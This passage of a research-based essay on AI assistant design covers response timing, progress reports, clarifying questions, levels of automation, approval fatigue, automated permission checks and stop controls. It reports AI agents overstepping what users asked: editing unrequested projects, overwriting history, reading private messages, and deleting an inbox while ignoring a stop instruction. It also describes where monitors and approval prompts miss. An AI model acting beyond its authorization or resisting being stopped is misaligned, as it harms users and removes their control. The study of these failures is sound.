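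Some participants seem to have judged the replies partly by the effort they imagined behind them. Users can learn something about an answer from the wait when a model has spent 20 seconds comparing flights, but not in this experiment, where the software was only holding back the text.

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow some replies, but note that this could be deceptive because users can't check how long a model needed. People who know little about a subject may be especially likely to overtrust a slow answer. The researchers recommend telling users about deliberate delays or letting them control the timing. The case for disclosure is strong, since the developer gets a better rating for the same text while the user waits longer. At five or six prompts per session, going from 2 seconds to 9 adds about 40 seconds of waiting. Some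 designers instead slow a system down to make users check its output more carefully.

The study also doesn't show that anyone prefers to wait. No participant compared two delays or chose between them, and an average rating can hide large differences between people. Participants were doing paid tasks in which a delay had no real consequences. Boris, late for his concert, might rate a 9-second reply as more thoughtful and still want the 2-second one.

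### Showing the work

In *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011), 118 participants used two imitation travel websites and then said which they would choose. Both websites found the same flights at the same prices, but one showed its results instantly and the other took 30 or 60 seconds. On the slow website, some participants saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites it was searching, with fares appearing as it "found" them.

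| What the slow website showed | Chose the slow site after 30 seconds | Chose the slow site after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Progress bar only | 42% | 23% |
| Progress bar and the search as it happened | 62% | 63% |

Showing the search raised preference for the slow website from a minority to a majority of participants. But participants disagreed in every version. More than a third preferred instant results even when the slow site displayed its search, and nearly a quarter chose a website where they had watched a progress bar for a full minute. Either default would have disappointed many people. The study also measured stated preferences after a single search on each site, and someone who books flights every week might lose interest in the display.

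Buell and Norton argue that people value a service more when they can see its work because the work looks like effort on their behalf, which makes them grateful. In another experiment, they showed some people a list of about 100 websites before a 30-second wait and showed others the search during the wait. The list made people believe that the service had searched more sites, but they rated its value at an average of 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.1 among those who watched the search. Seeing the work apparently mattered more than how much work people thought there was.

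Showing the work can backfire when the result is poor. In the last experiment, 280 people used an imitation dating website that found each of them a "perfect match". The compatibility score was always the same, but the researchers varied how attractive the person in the photo was. When the photo was unattractive, people who got the match instantly rated the service's value at 3.24 out of 7. Those who first watched the website search for 15 seconds rated it 2.47, and those who watched for 30 seconds rated it 2.10. With an attractive photo, watching a 15-second search seemed to raise the rating from 3.34 to 4.06, although the evidence for this increase was weaker. With a 30-second search, most of the increase disappeared.

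An assistant that describes its hotel search for four minutes and then recommends a fully booked hotel may therefore annoy Amira more than one that gives the same bad answer immediately. Developers can't count on progress displays to make up for unreliable results.

### Progress reports from an agent

The travel website's display was mostly for show, but an agent's reports can contain information the user needs. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested such reports with a voice assistant in a car mock-up. In the longer of two tasks, the assistant had to find a contact's address in an email, check the car's battery, add a charging stop and start the navigation.

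One version of the assistant made a clicking sound, showed "I am planning..." on a screen, and then stayed silent until it had a full answer. The other began the same way but reported its progress aloud and on the screen every five seconds, for example that it had found the address, and ended with a shorter summary. Both versions took 26 seconds for the three-step task and 45 seconds for the six-step task. All 45 participants used both versions. They did half of the tasks while just sitting in the car and half while keeping a simulated car in its lane with mouse clicks.

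The effect sizes below are, roughly, the average difference between the two versions divided by how much that difference varied from person to person.

| Participants' rating | Effect of progress reports |
|---|---|
| Perceived speed | +1.01 |
| User experience | +0.54 |
| Trust | +0.38 |
| Mental load and frustration | −0.26 |

The assistant with progress reports seemed much faster, although it took just as long. The reports helped most with the longer task. The silent version's speed rating fell from 4.10 out of 7 on the shorter task to 3.62 on the longer one, while the reporting version's fell from 5.19 to 4.97. Mental load was slightly lower with the extra messages, mainly because people were less frustrated, although the researchers had expected it to increase.

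The effect sizes give a rough idea of how many people benefited. If the differences between the two ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of about 1 would mean that around five in six people found the reporting assistant faster than the silent version, and an effect of 0.38 would mean that fewer than two in three trusted it more.

It's hard to say which part of the reporting helped. The silent version put everything into one long final message, so the study also compared several short messages with one long one. Several participants said that a single long summary was harder to take in. The study also had no version that only said "still working" every few seconds, which might have made the wait seem shorter with much less talking. Kirmayr and colleagues argue that users need to hear what the assistant has understood, based on earlier research and the interviews, but they didn't test this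 directly.

In the interviews, participants generally wanted full reports at first and fewer as the assistant proved reliable. One said, "With more trust, it can say less." They wanted full reports again when a task was new, ambiguous or risky, such as writing to a contact. For unimportant choices, many were happy for the assistant to just go ahead. For a fast-food stop, one participant said to pick whichever restaurant was quicker.

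Participants disagreed about what the assistant should do when the driver is listening to music or has passengers. Some wanted one condensed summary, while another said, "Even with music, I want the output when I ask for it." Many also asked for a way to mute the assistant. An assistant could reduce its reports for most people as they get used to it, but music alone doesn't indicate whether a particular driver wants silence.

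The participants were predicting what they would want after using the assistant for about an hour. None had used it long enough to find out whether they would want fewer reports. They also all worked for one car company. Their task, clicking a mouse to stay in a lane, is much less demanding than driving in traffic.

Current agents differ in how they report progress. Kirmayr and colleagues compared three products. The coding tool Cursor worked almost silently and offered details on demand. Manus, a general-purpose agent, narrated each step, and Perplexity, a search assistant, showed its planned steps but not the intermediate results. These choices may partly reflect how closely people watch each product. The results from the car apply to tasks of up to about a minute. An agent that reported every five seconds during a half-hour job would send 360 reports, and most users would presumably rather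 do something else while it works.

### When to ask a question

Progress reports require the user's attention, and clarifying questions also require a reply. When a request leaves out details, an assistant can guess them, ask for them all at once, or ask for them one at a time. Models tend to guess, according to research that Li and colleagues cite.

Whether guessing saves time depends on how much time a wrong guess wastes. Suppose Amira needs 10 seconds to answer a question and a minute to notice and correct a wrong guess. Asking then saves time on average if the guess would be wrong more than once in six times. If a wrong guess instead wastes 20 minutes she spent waiting, asking saves time on average even if the guess would be wrong only once in 100 times. An agent with a long job ahead should therefore ask about things that a chatbot could safely guess.

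People may be willing to answer more questions than designers expect. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) had people find products with a search system that narrowed the options by asking questions. On average, people were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions, and between 66 and 84 percent found the system helpful. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 12 and 17 percent of answers contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for. At 15 percent, someone who answers 15 questions gives about two wrong answers, so an assistant shouldn't treat every reply as a fixed requirement.

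These people were looking for a particular product and had agreed to use a system that works by asking questions. Someone who expects an immediate answer may be much less patient.

*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a large study of web search, found that good clarifying questions improved both people's results and their satisfaction. Poor and even middling questions did harm, so people might have been better off with none. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues define a question's quality as how far it clarifies what the user wants and helps to complete the search. One of their examples of a poor question is "What song information are you looking for?", which more or less asks the user to repeat the request. They also found that good questions later in a search could repair some of the damage from earlier poor ones. Showing only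 good questions worked better still and took users less effort.

A user who complains about being asked too much may therefore be objecting to the particular questions rather than how many there were. If the assistant responds by never asking again, it also stops asking questions that would have helped.

### When questions make users less careful

Even good clarifying questions can have a drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner, each with three firm requirements. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. The other half got a recommendation straight away. Every participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements.

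In one of the decisions, someone needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves or have somebody else do it. A flawed recommendation could fit their answer but still miss the deadline.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes, and more often accepted recommendations unchanged, including flawed ones. Accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, known as *overreliance*, was more common when the mistake was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Yet the two groups reported about the same general trust in the assistant, so a survey about trust would not have shown the difference in behavior.

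Some of the extra acceptance was probably reasonable, because the assistant could use the questions to tailor its recommendations to each person. Tailoring doesn't explain why people accepted more of the flawed recommendations, since they had the requirements from the start. Across both groups, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI, so few probably expected to miss the mistakes.

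In the lock example, the assistant could reduce this risk by listing the original requirements next to its recommendation: "Self-install, as you asked. Delivery takes nine days, which misses your one-week deadline." The user could then see the missed deadline without remembering to check for it. The experiment didn't test this remedy, and it would work only if the assistant compared the recommendation with the requirements correctly.

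### All at once or one at a time

When an assistant needs to ask several questions, how many it should ask at once depends partly on how long the user has to wait between them. Asking one at a time lets an early answer make later questions unnecessary. If Amira says that she will stay with a friend in Lisbon, the assistant doesn't need to ask about her hotel budget or preferred area. But each separate question adds another wait.

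Suppose there are three questions, each takes 5 seconds to answer, and half of the time the first answer makes the other two unnecessary. Let $w$ be the wait for each new message, in seconds. Asking everything at once takes $w + 15$ seconds. Asking one at a time takes $w + 5$ seconds if the first answer is enough and $3w + 15$ if it isn't, which averages $2w + 10$. Asking one at a time is therefore faster when

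$$2w + 10 < w + 15,$$

which means when $w$ is less than 5 seconds. With a 2-second wait, asking one at a time takes 14 seconds on average instead of 17. With a 20-second wait it takes 50 seconds instead of 35.

The user can also cause the wait. If Amira checks her phone only every ten minutes, three separate questions could delay the plan by half an hour. An assistant that notices her replies have slowed should probably ask its remaining questions in one message, even if she usually likes to answer them one by one.

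Some users adjust their step size when an assistant is slow. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, 12 participants, seven of them in the group with the 20-second delay, said the delay had changed how they wrote prompts, for instance by making them put more into each one. They were too few to change the average number of prompts, but the reaction is sensible, and a developer could mistake it for a preference for long exchanges.

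### Learning in small steps

Step size also matters when an assistant explains something. *A meta-analysis of the segmenting effect* (Rey, Beege and colleagues, 2019) combined 88 comparisons from 56 investigations of multimedia lessons. People remembered more and were better at applying what they had learned when a lesson came in meaningful segments than when it ran continuously, with small to medium effects. Segmenting also reduced mental load but made the lessons take longer.

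Part of the benefit might come from letting learners decide when to continue. But the same effects appeared when the system set the pace, so dividing the material or allowing extra time seems to help too.

Pauses improved recall more for learners who already knew the subject well than for beginners. This is consistent with the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can hinder advanced learners, because unneeded guidance adds material to read and a pause doesn't. An assistant that leaves out basic definitions for an expert therefore has no reason to assume that the expert also wants the whole explanation at once.

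The result probably applies less to written answers than to spoken ones, because a reader can stop after any sentence, while a continuous lesson keeps going whether or not the learner has understood. Headings and numbered steps may provide much of the same structure without making readers ask for the next part. Dividing up long text may still help, as in the small study of training data explanations.

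Not every user wants to learn better, either. Someone who wants to understand home networks may gladly spend longer on a lesson in small steps, but someone who needs their laptop to stay connected during a call in five minutes would find that lesson far too slow. The same person can also want different step sizes within one task. Before assembling a bookcase, they may want to see all twelve steps to check that they have the right screwdriver and enough floor space. Once they are holding two boards together, they want only the next step, and if the screw doesn't fit, they want the assistant to help with that before it goes on.

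## User control over what the AI does

The person assembling a bookcase wants small steps because they can only carry out one at a time, whereas Carla wants them so she can decide whether each step happens.

### Four kinds of control

When Carla tells her assistant to move the budget review, she sets the goal. If the assistant shows her the note to the attendees before sending it, she can approve or reject it. If she notices the assistant canceling the wrong meeting, she may be able to stop it. How much control she feels she has may not match what she can actually change.

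A designer can provide any of these forms of control without the others. Amira sets the goal without approving any actions, but she would still want to be able to stop an assistant that started emailing the whole company. A user who clicks "allow" on a command they don't understand has approved it without really deciding whether it should run.

People who work with agents seem to make most decisions about the goal themselves and leave most of the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify each meaningful decision in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as the user's or Claude's. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change.

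These shares measure who made the decisions, not who wanted to make them. Some users may have left the details to Claude because they couldn't judge them. A single "control" slider would still suit these users badly, because any setting would give them either too little say over the goal or too much work on the details.

### Levels of automation

Engineers often use a scale to describe how much a machine does on its own. A well-known one, in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), has ten levels. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 4, the computer suggests one option, and at level 5, it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to object before acting. At level 7, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at level 10, it decides everything and ignores the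 person.

Amira's assistant works at level 7 when it moves the meeting and then tells her. Carla's works at level 5 when it sends the note, but she is happy for it to look through calendars without asking. As Pochampally, An and Chen note in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Parasuraman and colleagues argued that the right level depends on the function being automated rather than the system as a whole. They distinguished gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An assistant with one level for all four would either ask Carla's permission to open a calendar or send messages she hasn't seen.

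*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer scale with five levels, each named after the role it leaves to the user. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scale to the budget review.

| Level | User's role | Moving the budget review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user picks Friday and tells the assistant to change the calendar |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the assistant compare times and share the work |
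| 3 | Consultant | The assistant runs the job but asks the user who has to attend |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant prepares everything and asks before it notifies anyone |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant does the whole job while the user can watch |

Staufer and colleagues placed 30 widely used agents on this scale, using public information up to the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3, stopping after each set of actions to wait for the user. Agents that operate a web browser worked at levels 4 and 5. One product could cover several levels, with ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" mode at levels 3 to 5. Someone who chooses a chat assistant because it seems cautious may not expect it to act alone in another mode.

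The agents also asked for approval at different points. Some coding agents asked before they edited files or ran commands, while several browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. An agent that asks only before logging in or paying would send Carla's email to a colleague without showing it to her first.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

An agent that sometimes acts alone and sometimes asks needs a way to choose between the two. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed that the agent should compare the expected value of each option, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. His example was a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule the meetings mentioned in it.

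Suppose that a right action is worth 10 to the user, a wrong one costs 30, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking costs $c$, because it interrupts the user, but it prevents every wrong action. If $p$ is the probability that the action is right, the values are

$$\text{act: } 10p - 30(1-p) = 40p - 30, \qquad \text{ask: } 10p - c, \qquad \text{do nothing: } 0.$$

Acting is better than doing nothing when $p$ is above 0.75. Asking is better than both when

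$$\frac{c}{10} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{30}.$$

For a user who hardly minds interruptions, with $c = 2$, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is between 0.2 and about 0.93. For a user with $c = 8$, it should never ask, and should act only when its confidence is above 0.75.

| Confidence that the action is right | Value of acting | Value of asking, $c = 2$ | Value of asking, $c = 8$ | Best choice, $c = 2$ | Best choice, $c = 8$ |
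|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −10 | 3 | −3 | ask | do nothing |
| 0.80 | 2 | 6 | 0 | ask | act |
| 0.95 | 8 | 7.5 | 1.5 | act | act |

At a confidence of 0.8 for both users, the same agent should ask one and act for the other. With these values, asking is never the best choice when $c$ is above 7.5. The value of $c$ can also change for one person during a day. For Carla, it might be 2 when she is at her desk and 8 when she is in the middle of a presentation.

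Some users value a right action less if they didn't approve it, which the example doesn't account for. Suppose a correct message that Carla hasn't seen is worth 4 to her instead of 10. An agent that is certain to be right then gains 4 by acting and 8 by asking. It should ask her whenever its confidence is above 0.2, and making it more accurate would never change that.

The rule also depends on an accurate value of $p$. If an agent is 95 percent confident but right only 80 percent of the time, it acts without asking when $c = 2$ and gains an average of 2, although asking would have gained an average of 6. The rule also assumes that the user catches the wrong actions, and many users don't.

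### What people say they want to hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults who had all used AI before how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do it completely. The survey had 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The scale ran from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), with 2 meaning "a moderate amount".

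| Area | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

The averages are close together for every area except mental health, but individual answers vary widely. In personal finance, people gave the AI the entire task in 17 percent of answers and none of it in 19 percent. For mental health, they rejected any automation in nearly a third of answers but gave the AI the entire task in one in ten. Some of this variation comes from the different tasks within each area, but a designer who knows only that a request is about money still knows little about how much freedom the user wants to give the AI.

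People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more. With other factors held constant, each additional point on a five-point trust scale was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it. A better agent might persuade someone who fears mistakes to delegate more, but not someone who enjoys planning their own holidays.

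Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. They conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human makes the final decision. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet participants explicitly kept a right to review, approve, choose or override in only 8.8 percent of the usable answers, while in 48 percent they asked the AI to carry out the task or take an action.

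Because the figure is so low, the evidence that users generally want to keep final approval is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The other 91 percent might still object to an agent acting unchecked, since the question didn't mention approval and someone imagining a helpful assistant may not think of the moment when it sends something.

People may not notice this wish until an agent acts. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. None of them had used a comparable agent. They completed five tasks, such as finding a payment deadline, planning two busy days and emailing a professor, and rated each one on scales from 1 to 5.

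The students most wanted the agent to ask first in the email task (4.65), where their trust also fell most sharply, to 3.10. They didn't react the same way to the task of checking whether an assignment was ready to submit, although its stakes were higher. They also regretted letting the agent act without showing them a preview, even when they rated the result as successful. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*. Similarly, Carla in the example values an unapproved message less even when it is correct.

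The study suggests that people most want to approve an action when it is both irreversible and visible to others. That seems plausible, but only one of the five tasks had the agent contact someone else. In the assignment task, the agent only identified the right file and checked for missing material, so a student could look at its answer before submitting anything. The study therefore can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of having a professor read the result.

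People in the survey were unusually willing to hand communication over to the AI, while those in the experiment wanted to approve it. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the survey measured how much of the work people wanted the AI to do, and the experiment measured whether they wanted it to check before acting. Carla might well want her assistant to write the whole email and still want to read it before it goes out.

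In a negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), more participants preferred an AI that advised them (107) than one that negotiated for them (47) or coached them (37), although delegating the negotiation produced the best outcomes overall. One person liked having "full control", while another said, "I prefer that someone else make the decision." Making the adviser the default would have suited only about 56 percent of those who picked one of the three.

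### Where experienced users draw the line

Software practitioners use agents often enough to have more detailed preferences. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all of the 107 were more willing to give an agent read-only access. About 69 percent were less willing to let it delete files, 56 percent would never give it full administrator access, and 62 percent would never give it access to sensitive data.

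Practitioners with similar jobs and tools also differed in how they wanted to give permission. About 22 percent refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each request, while 21 percent approved requests by default. The researchers recruited participants through contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

Approval depended on the task as well as the type of action. Two thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others, which it had permission to edit. A setting such as "may edit files" can't prevent this kind of mistake, because it allows edits regardless of what the user asked for.

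Refusals can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee turned down several of the agent's requests while fixing a program. The agent then stopped asking and continued in another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. If Carla refuses to let her assistant email the finance lead, she may dislike the wording, or she may not want it to contact the finance lead at all, in which case a calendar invitation would be no better. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say which they mean.

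### From approving actions to stopping them

When users take part can matter as much as how often they do. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. Wheeler and colleagues summarize the study as finding that both the quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected trust and performance. Pochampally and colleagues take from the same study that people can easily misplace their trust when a plan looks plausible but contains subtle errors. Having users approve every action therefore won't help much if bad actions look as reasonable as good ones.

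Approval also works better before later steps build on a mistake. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the final result. If an agent planning a trip picks the wrong week, the user would rather find out before it chooses the flight, hotel and restaurant.

Some agents also start work without being asked, so users can't choose when it begins. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu and colleagues had 18 people program with an assistant that waited for prompts and with versions that offered help on their own. The unrequested help made people more efficient but also disrupted their work, though less so when the assistant showed where it was working and what its help referred to. Pochampally and colleagues cite earlier research by Adam and colleagues, in which people felt more in control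 when they started the handover themselves than when the system did.

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to approve fewer individual actions and interrupt it more often. A February 2026 study by Anthropic, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it in about 9 percent of work steps, compared with 5 percent for new users.

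Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An increase in automatic approval therefore doesn't simply mean that users have lost interest in control.

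The comparison doesn't prove that experience changes people. Users who dislike leaving an agent alone may stop using Claude Code before their 750th session, which would raise the automatic approval rate among those who remain. Intervening late is also unusually safe in programming, because developers can often restore an earlier version of a file, while an email sent to a professor can't be taken back.

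Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of these cases and asked for approval for an action in only 11 percent. The more common kind of question gives users a say in the approach, where they already make most of the decisions.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval prompts tend to pay less attention to them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was careful at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". A third of the surveyed practitioners said they had become less careful over time.

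Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in a much larger group, users approve 97 percent of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If only one action in 100 were bad, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99 percent. The difference between plans and actions also doesn't show that people are better at finding mistakes in plans, since a user may reject a sound plan just to change part of it. But people seem more likely to have an opinion about a plan than about a technical command, which fits the way they divide decisions with Claude.

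To test how well people catch bad actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. An automated check blocked the same command in 937 cases (89 percent). In 800 cases only the automated check blocked it, and in six only the person did.

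Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue seems to explain the decline, but it can't be the main reason for the poor result, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and others may never have read them.

The company was studying its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the code, which wasn't their own, so developers protecting years of work might do better. The dangerous commands were also deliberately made obvious. The result is good evidence that a prompt doesn't guarantee a careful decision, but the exact rates may not apply to ordinary use.

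Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent with the automated check. This supports the experiment's result, although users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

The result matters for Horvitz's rule, because the earlier example assumed that asking prevents every wrong action. If users catch only a share $d$ of wrong actions and approve all the right ones, the value of asking becomes

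$$10p - c - 30(1-p)(1-d).$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $c = 2$, this simplifies to $6d$, while acting without asking is worth 2. Asking is worthwhile only if the user catches more than a third of the wrong actions. At the testers' rate of 13.6 percent, asking is worth about 0.8, which is less than acting without asking. An agent could get more value from each prompt by asking less often, at moments when the user will read it.

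### What an automated check can replace

Claude Code's auto mode is an automated check that takes over some approvals from the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, then judges whether an action could do harm and whether the user authorized it. The model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one can't change its decision. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

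In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far while trying to help. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. A request to clean up some proposed changes, for example, doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

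Whether the check is an improvement depends on what the user did before. It is safer than letting the agent run with no check, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic says the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

The automated check also doesn't cover every reason users want to approve actions. It screens for dangerous or unauthorized actions, and a polite note about Friday's meeting is neither. If Carla wants to read the note because she knows how the finance lead reacts to short messages, the check will let it through and she will be just as annoyed.

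Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Someone like Amira gets fewer interruptions without any effort. Users can still switch back to manual approval, but someone like Carla has to know that the setting exists.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could write rules before the agent starts, instead of approving every action or letting a model decide what to allow. Yan (2026) compared these three designs in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experimental study independent of the companies that make agents. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent handled email, a trip to the airport and some follow-up work.

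The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the assigned tasks required. The other seven were *overreach*, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. In one of three designs, participants approved or refused every action. In another, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

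| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. The difference from approving each action was statistically reliable, but the difference from automated review was less certain. The rules led to fewer prompts but took time to set up, so they didn't reliably save time over 18 actions. They would probably save more time over weeks of use.

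The rules had little effect because participants mostly chose not to decide in advance. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". When the agent then asked, they usually agreed. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules.

An "ask" rule makes sense for someone who can't foresee every case. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested, and "always allow" would have let the AI buy the lounge pass. A narrower rule, such as allowing payments only for things the user has named, might have let people decide more in advance, but the experiment didn't test one.

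It's harder to explain why people approved 67 percent of the overreach actions they saw under their own rules, compared with 40 percent when they were asked about every action. Part of the difference could come from who saw the prompts, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see the actions it blocked. But even counting those blocked actions, 60 percent of all overreach went ahead under the rules, compared with 40 percent when people had to decide on each action. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan didn't test this.

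Automated review had a different weakness. The model correctly sent all seven overreach actions to the participant, but people approved 46 percent of them. Unlike Claude Code's check, this one could not block an action itself.

Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, so not every approval of overreach was a mistake. Of the participants who had to approve each action, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them may have been glad of the extra help. Only 35 percent let it read private messages. Participants were spending imaginary money in a session of about 11 minutes, and they might have been stricter with their own.

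People who had to approve each action in Yan's study blocked 60 percent of overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the actions were very different. But Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, which were written in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved. Approval may work reasonably well when there are few prompts and people understand them.

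Participants reported feeling highly in control in all three designs, with no reliable difference between them, although the rules let through the most overreach. A developer who relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore miss that the rules protected people less. Repeated approvals are also poor evidence of what a user wants, because they may come from fatigue or a deadline. An assistant that learns a user's autonomy setting from them could wrongly conclude that the user wants to be left out of decisions.

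### The ability to stop

Users who don't want to approve an agent's actions may still need to stop it. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms only let users stop all of their agents at once. With some browser agents, users couldn't easily step in until the agent had finished.

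An instruction to the model isn't a reliable substitute for a stop control. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent then began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Text in the conversation influences what a model does but can't block its actions. A dependable stop has to work outside the model, for instance by cutting off its access to the inbox.

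Even a reliable stop helps only if the user can act in time. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels (level 6 on the ten-level scale). The countdown would spare Amira the prompts and give her a few seconds to notice a mistake, but it wouldn't help if she were asleep. Approval in advance is safer for irreversible actions, provided the user reads the prompt.

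Users should also have more say over approval prompts than over whether an agent can be stopped. If Amira turns off prompts for her own calendar, she mostly takes the risk herself. If nobody can stop an agent that is sending wrong messages, her colleagues suffer the effects of a preference they never expressed. Anthropic argues against rules requiring approval for every action, because they would add friction without necessarily improving safety. The company benefits when its agents are interrupted less, but its data and Yan's both show how easily people approve things they shouldn't. The argument doesn't apply to a stop button, which doesn't interrupt anyone until it is needed.

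Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models would require this kind of control. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the September draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail a task if the only alternative was to work around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Under such a rule, Amira could still turn off every approval prompt, but she couldn't choose an assistant that refuses to stop when told to.

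## Which differences between users are stable

An assistant has no record of what a new user wants. If it could tell that the person resembles Amira more than Carla, it might choose suitable settings from the first message. The argument for tailoring assistants to types of user in this way has four premises:

1. People differ in how they want an assistant to explain, pace its work and share control.
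2. The differences are stable, and someone can measure them.
3. The setting that works best for a person depends on them.
4. The gain from tailoring exceeds its cost, including the cost of wrong guesses.

People clearly do differ, as the split over the imitation travel websites showed. The other premises are much less certain.

### Stable traits and changing preferences

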